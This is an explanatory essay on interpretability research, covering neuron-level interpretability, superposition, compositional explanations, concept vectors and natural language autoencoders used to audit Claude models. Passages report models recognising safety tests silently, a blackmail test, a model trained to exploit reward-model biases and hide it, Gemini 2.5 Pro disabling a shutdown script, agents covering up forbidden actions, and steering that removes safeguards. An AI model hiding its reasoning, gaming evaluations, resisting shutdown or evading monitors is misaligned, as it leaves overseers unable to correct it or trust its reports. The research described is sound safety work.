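Here h is the residual stream, g is the list of gate weights and u is a second list of weights. SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and brings large negative ones close to zero. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron has much effect, and when the gate is open, the second sum determines the sign of that effect.

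Suppose the first entry of h is 2 when a word is the subject of its sentence and −2 when it isn't, and the second entry is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A neuron with g = [1, 0] and u = [0, 1] then has an activation of 1.76 for cats as subject and −1.76 for dogs as subject, so it adds its output vector to the stream for cats and subtracts it for dogs. For words that aren't the subject, the activation is weaker, at −0.24 for cats and 0.24 for dogs.

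This neuron does a small piece of role binding, because it multiplies information about the word by information about its role. Its positive and negative values also have different meanings, so researchers often describe the two "poles" of a neuron separately.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known evidence against reading neurons individually comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. One of its neurons responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they attributed it to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. If so, the grouping of concepts in a neuron would be nearly arbitrary, and researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could study anything else.

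In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce the evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In* (2020). According to 高 (2026), in a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone titled *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the new reading is that the neuron responds to V shapes. Fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels push its activation in the opposite direction.

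The mistake came partly from the tools. Researchers used to study a neuron by having an algorithm construct the image that activated it most. Because the training data contained many cats and dogs, these images included whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata's team kept the algorithm closer to the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what suppressed each neuron.

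*Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and proposed that the network was storing "car" in a combination of those neurons for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. The network had seen far more dogs than cars in training, so the constructed images all showed dogs. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit in *Zoom In*, and knows of no other published example.

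The last layer of InceptionV1 was still hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in the network's design. Later design improvements, with the same model size and training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, and found all of them broadly interpretable. The most direct test was to cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrain the network from scratch. According to 高, the ten neurons stayed interpretable, but each covered more. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

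This is good evidence that image networks don't pack unrelated things together whenever they run short of neurons. It doesn't contradict the toy models of superposition, whose features were unrelated by design, leaving no similar ones to merge. Language models may fall between these two cases. An image network can merge similar curve detectors into a coarser one that is still useful, but a language model can't merge two people's birth years and still answer questions about both.

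### Recursive generalization

Early studies found few interpretable neurons in language models. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata now estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

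Neurons with "one main job" can still respond to quite different things. Cammarata attributes this to recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to things related to those it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, but the first and last responses look unrelated because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

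The two accounts make different predictions, since under superposition "iy" could have shared a neuron with almost anything. But an imaginative observer can connect almost any two concepts with enough steps. The training history provides better evidence, because new responses should appear one at a time, each close to an existing one. Cammarata reports this pattern everywhere the team has looked. It would also help to know how often a judge accepts a chain of steps between two randomly chosen concepts.

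The 90 per cent figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The team's software also listed several unrelated functions for it, but many of these were cases where the next word was "boat", which the software missed because it examined only the preceding text. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 per cent, though in small samples. The figure also depends on whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentages a rough indication.

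For someone monitoring a model, everything a neuron responds to now matters more than how it developed. If a monitor labels a neuron "iy", the label is wrong whenever "do it yourself" activates it, even if the neuron developed in a sensible way. The model can distinguish the two cases by which other neurons are active, so the monitor would also have to read combinations of neurons.

### Where superposition could remain

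Cammarata's argument concerns polysemanticity and superposition, which people often confuse. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda, which explains that superposition among neurons implies polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. For example, two neurons could represent one feature as [0.71, 0.71] and another as [0.71, −0.71]. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features aren't in superposition because their directions are perpendicular. Finding that each neuron responds to only one feature would be evidence against superposition among the neurons, but wouldn't rule it out in the residual stream.

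Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects well-trained models that are close to full capacity to have superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, so about 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, and their output vectors have to overlap. Linsefors also notes that a method for dividing up a model's weights found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

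If this is right, much of the theory of superposition still applies to the stream, and the dispute about neurons concerns a different part of the network.

### Which activations a model needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supplied the measurements behind Cammarata's argument. The model studied was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feed-forward layers contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the selected experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9 per cent.

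That is a small average increase in loss, but it could come from rare, large failures. If the loss rose from 2 to 2.058, for example, the increase might be the same on every token, or it might come entirely from one token in a hundred. The loss on each of those tokens would then rise by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less probable. Some weak activations do matter. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which both of a neuron's sums are negative, like the 0.24 for dogs in the example above.

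They then traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes ("Colorado" and "tornado" share an ending). They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their method defines a neuron's role by its connections, so two texts that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the network processes them in similar ways.

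AI agents experimented on the neurons and described each one in words. To test the descriptions, the researchers had a second model use them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers also switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. Some texts written using the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

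The 95 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because random text rarely mentions Colorado and so can't show whether the description separates Colorado from Utah. Accuracy can also mislead when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand and the predictions are wrong 5 per cent of the time, a thousand passages produce about one correct detection and fifty false alarms.

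Researchers also need to check descriptions of neurons against a random baseline. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the people's emotions, because they had deliberately left out a statistical correction. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that interpretability research is open to the same kind of error, since probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues compared their neurons with random directions. The texts they wrote to activate neurons are also hard to dismiss as an artefact, because a vague or mistaken description would rarely lead to a record activation.

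testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that all such results depend on the texts that researchers use. People want to understand models partly to anticipate what they will do in unfamiliar situations. The post therefore asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around safeguards. It also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

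### Larger models use more neurons

The sparsity result came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent. In the families without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family:

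| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These models are much less sparse than the one that Tigges and colleagues studied. Part of the difference arises because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert, active on every token, that Tigges and colleagues left untouched and did not count. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert and ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them instead of 7.8 per cent.

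The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, each neuron's strongest activations fell on only a few different tokens, but only among the tokens that the router had sent to it. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. A defender of this view can reasonably count the router's sorting as part of the explanation, since the router is part of the network, but then the neurons make sense only together with the router. inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether the same is true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

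Individual neurons could still be interpretable despite these numbers. A large model has more to represent, and each of the 286,000 parts could be clear on its own. The numbers matter more for composition, because even a complete list of the hundreds of thousands of parts active on a single token would need a short account of how they work together.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its one function is to add "John", but it looks polysemantic when judged only by what activates it, and an automatically generated description of when it is active doesn't mention the name.

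They read the contributions with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens estimates which words a vector in the middle of a model makes the model more likely to output later. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

This low figure suggests that the output vectors are not arbitrary mixtures, at least of concepts that the J-lens can detect. But Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues hold that the concepts a model is ready to put into words are a small part of its processing. A neuron could add both "John" and something that has no word, such as a tag linking John to a particular sentence, and still appear to add only one concept.

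Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Since a neuron's output vector is fixed, the new finding is that different layers process it in much the same way. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation of systematicity similarly requires each part to contribute about the same meaning wherever it occurs.

Facts are spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is still readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context turns on, and apply this idea to safety tasks.

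### Features built from groups of neurons

Many concepts may not have a neuron of their own. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for groups of neurons that are active together. They collected the activations of one layer in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY.

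Each column of Z is a feature, defined as a weighted group of neurons, and Y contains the strength of each feature on each token. Y has no negative entries, so the method can add features but never subtract them. It also keeps only the largest weights in each group.

Suppose three neurons have activations [2, 1, 0] on "Monday" and [2, 0, 1] on "Tuesday". These two lists can be the columns of Z. The first neuron belongs to both groups, and each of the others belongs to one. Shafran and colleagues found this pattern for the days of the week, which share a core of neurons and differ in others that promote or suppress particular days. When they applied the method again to the features it had found, it combined fine-grained concepts such as JavaScript and Python into the broader concept of programming.

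A group also defines a direction in the residual stream, Σ z_j v_j, where z_j is the weight of neuron j in the group. The neuron view and the linear view therefore describe the same vector at different stages. The neuron view adds an explanation of how the model produces the vector and why the vectors for Monday and Tuesday are similar.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, features built this way steered the models' text towards a concept better than sparse autoencoder features or directions computed from labelled examples. They were about as good as sparse autoencoder features at detecting concepts. More than three-quarters of them responded more to sentences about their concept than to neutral ones, which is a low bar. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the labels and graded the steered texts. The 100 to 400 features for each layer are also far from a full inventory of what the layer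 represents.

The weekday groups show that such a scheme is only partly systematic. Someone who knew the groups for six days could predict that the seventh uses the same core neurons, but not which neurons distinguish it from the other days.

### A formal test of an explanation

These studies use different standards for a good explanation, such as one job, few active neurons or accurate predictions. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a single definition based on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. An explanation breaks a model into parts and gives each part a meaning. Combining the meanings must lead to the same result as combining the parts and observing what the whole does. Mathematicians say that the two routes "commute":

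meaning(g after f) = meaning(g) after meaning(f).

Take a network with two inputs x and y, each either 0 or 1, and one neuron:

a = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = x + y − 2a.

In one explanation, a means "both inputs are on", and the output step means "count the inputs that are on, and subtract two if both are". Together, these mean "exactly one input is on". The network's outputs for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the explanation is correct for every input.

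Now suppose someone labels the neuron "at least one input is on". For (1, 0), the combined labels predict 1 − 2 = −1, but the output is 1. The explanation fails on (1, 0) and (0, 1), where exactly one input is on. In both cases, the label is off by 1 for the neuron's activation, but the predicted output is off by 2 because the output step doubles that activation. An error in one label can therefore grow when the label is combined with others.

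Faithfulness, or agreement with the model, isn't enough to make an explanation good, because a table of all inputs and outputs is perfectly faithful. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also score an explanation by its complexity, and treat the search for a good one as an optimisation problem. The advantage of a compositional explanation over a table grows with the number of inputs. A table showing whether an odd number of twenty inputs are on needs 1,048,576 rows, while a compositional explanation describes the two-input network once and applies it nineteen times.

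Gauderis and colleagues also define "compressive refinement", which restructures a model into simpler parts without changing what it does. If training had produced nineteen pieces that did the same job with different weights, a refinement could replace them with one reusable piece. They prove a condition under which compressing the breakdown guarantees an explanation that is more concise and fits human understanding better, and they describe several existing methods as special cases. A related project, CompInterp (2025), designs networks to be compositional from the start, so researchers can analyse them from their weights.

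The framework makes clear what an explanation has to achieve, but it doesn't guarantee that a large language model has an explanation that is both short and faithful. A faithful one may need a long list of exceptions.

### From legible parts to a rule for wholes

By this standard, the neuron studies are incomplete, because they mostly test descriptions one neuron at a time. A test of composition would replace many neurons with their descriptions at once. Replacing a single neuron's activations with predicted ones left 27 per cent of the repairable damage. If such damage added up, a model running entirely on descriptions would suffer more than a quarter of the damage from deleting every neuron, enough to ruin it. But the errors might instead partly cancel or grow from layer to layer.

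Weights can also be misleading even when the parts they connect are easy to interpret. This is the main concern of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), which also maintains that neurons are polysemantic. The direct effect of one part on a later one depends on the dot product of the first part's output vector and the second part's input weights. If a neuron for French poetry writes [1, 0] and a neuron for tax law reads with [0.6, 0.8], the connection has a strength of 0.6. This connection may exist only because the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep all features orthogonal, and it has no effect on texts that never activate both neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, so a list of connections would include a great many that do nothing useful.

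Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study such interference, and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps. Discarding the unhelpful connections would give a simpler account of what the model learned to do. But an unusual text about both French poetry and tax law could activate an unhelpful connection, so an account meant to predict failures has to include them.

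Larger units such as circuits might give shorter rules, but CarolusRenniusVitellius argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026) that researchers still lack a clear definition of a circuit. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted substantially from its long-term aim of breaking models into components towards research that could help safety work within 18 months.

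## The view that safety is best served by translating internals into human terms

A team that investigates a model for safety usually has a practical question, such as whether the model recognised a test or why it misreported a result. Translation methods try to put the relevant activation into words, which could let the team answer the question without a complete list of the model's parts. These methods don't need a theory of whether representations combine as sums, bound pairs or curves, and people who know nothing about vectors can read the answer and challenge it.

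### Finding a concept that someone has named

The simplest way to translate a model's internals is to label them with human concepts. In February 2026, *Science* published a study by Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan of MIT and colleagues, who searched several large models for 512 concepts. These were fears (of marriage, or of buttons), kinds of expert, moods, favourite places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. To find "conspiracy theorist", for example, the researchers compared a model's activations on 100 prompts related to conspiracies with those on 100 other prompts.

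Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, had set out the method in an earlier paper. At each layer, they train a predictor f to output 1 for activations from prompts about the concept and 0 for the rest. The predictor is nonlinear, because its output is a weighted sum of how similar the new activation is to each labelled one. To get a direction from it, they compute the gradient ∇f at every example, which is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and average the product of each gradient with itself:

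M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ.

The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction in which changes to the activation affect the prediction most.

Suppose a concept is present whenever the first entry of the activation is far from zero in either direction. The gradients at two examples might be [2, 0] and [−2, 0], which average to [0, 0]. But the product of each gradient with itself has 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so M picks out [1, 0]. The usual simple method, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, could give zero here. The procedure then repeats with a measure of similarity that gives more weight to the directions in M. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so a follow-up paper, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), uses a correlation to choose which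 way the vector points.

The researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the concept vector to the activation of every token at every layer. When they strengthened "conspiracy theorist", a model explained the famous Apollo 17 photograph of Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. When they strengthened "anti-refusal", a model gave instructions for robbing a bank. Radhakrishnan argues that people can use the method to find and reduce such weaknesses, but anyone with access to a model's activations can also use it to remove safeguards.

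Beaglehole and colleagues also steered towards two concepts at once by adding their vectors, and got dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. This is some evidence that concepts compose by addition, especially since two earlier studies had reported failures with such sums. But a few striking examples don't show how often adding vectors works.

The same vectors can detect a concept. On HaluEval, a benchmark of true and made-up answers, a detector reading Llama-3.1-8B's activations was right 93.8 per cent of the time. When asked directly, Llama was right 60 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 65.2 per cent. But the detector was trained on labelled examples from the benchmark, and ordinary logistic regression on all layers did almost as well (93.5 per cent), so the gain came mostly from training on the activations and very little from the nonlinear method. On another benchmark, FAVA, the best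 detector scored 68.4 per cent and GPT-4o 66.9, a difference smaller than the variation between trials.

Radhakrishnan compares the method to fishing with bait for one species. The method suits a team monitoring a known danger, but an auditor who sees a model behave strangely often doesn't know which concept to look for.

### From an activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe a model's activations in a passage of English, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives a list of feature strengths (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Researchers don't have to choose a concept to look for first.

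The autoencoder consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation h inserted in place of a token's vector. It writes an explanation a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor receives only this explanation. It has the model's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear step that turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h, written ĥ. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

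Plain copies of the model can't do this, because the verbalizer has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

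The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes explanations, the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation, and training makes explanations that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor is trained at the same time, by ordinary regression on the same explanations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared reconstruction error divided by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. Suppose the only activations are [1, 0] and [0, 1]. Their mean is [0.5, 0.5], and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are [0.8, 0.2] and [0.2, 0.8], each squared error is 0.08, and the score is 1 - 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. The real autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from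 the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

The training doesn't reward explanations for being true or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. The explanations also became more informative during training, for instance about a user's occupation, but some gains were small. On one classification test, for example, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. Explanations often contain invented details, so the researchers rely on themes that recur at neighbouring tokens and look for confirmation by other methods.

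Unlike a list of labels, a sentence can state who is deceiving whom. The two models have to learn together how an activation corresponds to sentences, so nobody needs to write down the rule.

In one experiment of this kind, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of the activation at the end of the reward rule. They ran the old and new explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random vector had less effect. An earlier edit that changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" had worked about half the time, but it might only have made the word "mouse" more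 likely. The edit to "penalty" didn't name a number, so it is better evidence that the explanation had captured information the model was using. However, the behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Four other conversations, which ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, followed the same pattern, and their explanations rarely referred to the wrong language.

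The model seemed to be inferring the user's native language from almost no evidence, so the team suspected a problem in its training data. They found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. This is a good case for open-ended translation, because it is hard to think of a question that would have led the team to those examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a system asked directly whether the model had inferred that the user was Russian could have guessed yes.

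In another case, the team gave Opus 4.6 a calculation with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations indicated that it had worked out the answer in advance, and they mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer. From these translations, the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They then tested the first conclusion with a method based on decomposition, tracing the effects of sparse autoencoder features, and found that the model's own answer had outweighed the tool's.

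The most extensive study looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised tests without mentioning it. A developer learns little from a safety test if the model behaves better because it knows it is being tested. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test, but an explanation of its internals included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

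To measure how common this was, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent on real conversations with users who had agreed to share them. In the destructive-actions test, the model never voiced suspicion. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

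A transcript counts if any of its 50 explanations qualifies, which could easily produce false alarms. If one explanation in a thousand mistakenly mentioned a test, independently of the others, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count. The low rate on real conversations implies fewer than one mistake in about 5,000 explanations. But test prompts may look like exams whether or not the model recognises them as tests, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were within noise. The rate also rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away.

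The measure is therefore useful for comparisons, but it doesn't estimate how often the model recognises a test. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

### A model with a planted motive

The findings of an audit of a real model can't be checked against a known answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training texts included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the reward models that companies use to score answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

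The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It won if it discovered that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Finding a single bias, such as chocolate in recipes, was not enough. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents without one won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Neither kind of autoencoder was trained on the Oxford documents, although the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the model that was trained on them.

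This is at least a fourfold improvement, but the agents still failed more than four times in five. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 72 to 80 per cent. The auditor would still have to recognise the right report. In this experiment, a grader who already knew the answer did that. Agents with a simpler tool, a search of the pretraining texts, usually found the Oxford documents quickly, and the autoencoder didn't help them. The output of an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the concept of reward-model bias, so an auditor may also have to try several layers.

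Translating activations into text takes so much computation that the method is practical only for investigations. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so explaining a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens. Checking for a concept with a vector takes one dot product at each layer, which makes it practical for continuous monitoring once auditors know what to monitor.

Others are working on translations that are easier to produce or cover more. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the J-lens, which reads likely future words from an activation. They sort activations into clusters, estimate a linear map for each cluster, and learn how to combine the maps, mostly by discarding clusters that give poor readings. The resulting single linear map for each layer finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Steinhardt (2026), in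 *Foundation Models for Oversight*, plans to train a model on many experiments with another model, so that it could answer questions about the second model, such as whether it has an objective it wouldn't disclose. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Anwen Hao proposes describing in words what happens between two layers, which is closer to describing how a model combines information.

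### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The case for translation also concerns how researchers should spend their time. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to tell what the part did. Existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools, where the behaviors that now matter most occur.

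Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The team made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a very incomplete understanding was enough to repair an important safety test.

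It showed that the 0 per cent was misleading, but the 8 per cent is harder to interpret. The post also reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. A vector may change more than the belief it is named after, so the rate alone doesn't show how a model would behave if it believed the situation was real. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty.

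They recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety, finding a task on current models that measures progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first. For instance, when Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning, in which the model seemed confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team didn't need to examine its internals.

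### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

That shortcut depends on models writing down their reasoning, which they do less and less. In Anthropic's priorities update of December 2026, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, reading a model's activations will become more important for catching problems.

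Another reason to translate internals into human terms is to investigate real incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such an incident to the public often requires saying what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Translation methods suit this because an investigator needs an account of one episode that others can follow.

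In the update, Anthropic's team still lists the basic science of model cognition and generalization among its main directions, along with monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior. It also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, and it has begun research that describes cognition at different levels of abstraction. The team now gives less priority to breaking models into components, which was the part of its old programme closest to a theory of composition.

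### Does this abandon understanding?

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, the critic said, could not have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them, and a rule that research should prove useful within ten years might have stopped them both. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when researchers judge work by both understanding and performance, they soon judge it by performance alone. It adds that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it reports.

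It is too strong to say that the approach fails on performance, given the results on the planted motive and on the training data behind the Russian replies. The criticism about understanding is fair, though, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their method reveals nothing about how representations combine across layers.

Nanda and colleagues reply that tasks can measure understanding too. Two examples are finding a model's hidden goal and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. They don't ask anyone to stop ambitious work, which they call one bet among several, but they want to judge it by its results on tasks rather than by how closely it reconstructs activations. A theory of composition, however abstract its mathematics, would pass a task-based test that matters for safety if it predicted which untested combinations of requests would get past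 a model's safeguards.

This standard is reasonable for a theory that can already make predictions, but too strict for one that still needs years of work. The results also depend on the choice of task. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

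## What a translation into human categories leaves out

A translation into human categories can correctly describe what one activation contains and still leave an auditor unable to predict the activation when known parts combine in a new way. An account of compositional structure gives a rule for making that prediction.

### Labels, sentences and rules

Suppose a model reads "The contractor asked the assistant to hide the error from the client", and an auditor examines the activation at the full stop. A set of probes might return the labels "contractor", "assistant", "client", "error" and "hiding". These labels don't show who asks, who is asked to hide the error, and who must not find out. The three people could fill those roles in six ways, and the labels would fit all six.

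A natural language autoencoder might return the sentence "the contractor wants the assistant to conceal a mistake from the client". English grammar shows who does what, so the sentence allows only one arrangement of these concepts. The objection that translation discards structure therefore applies to lists of labels but not to full sentences.

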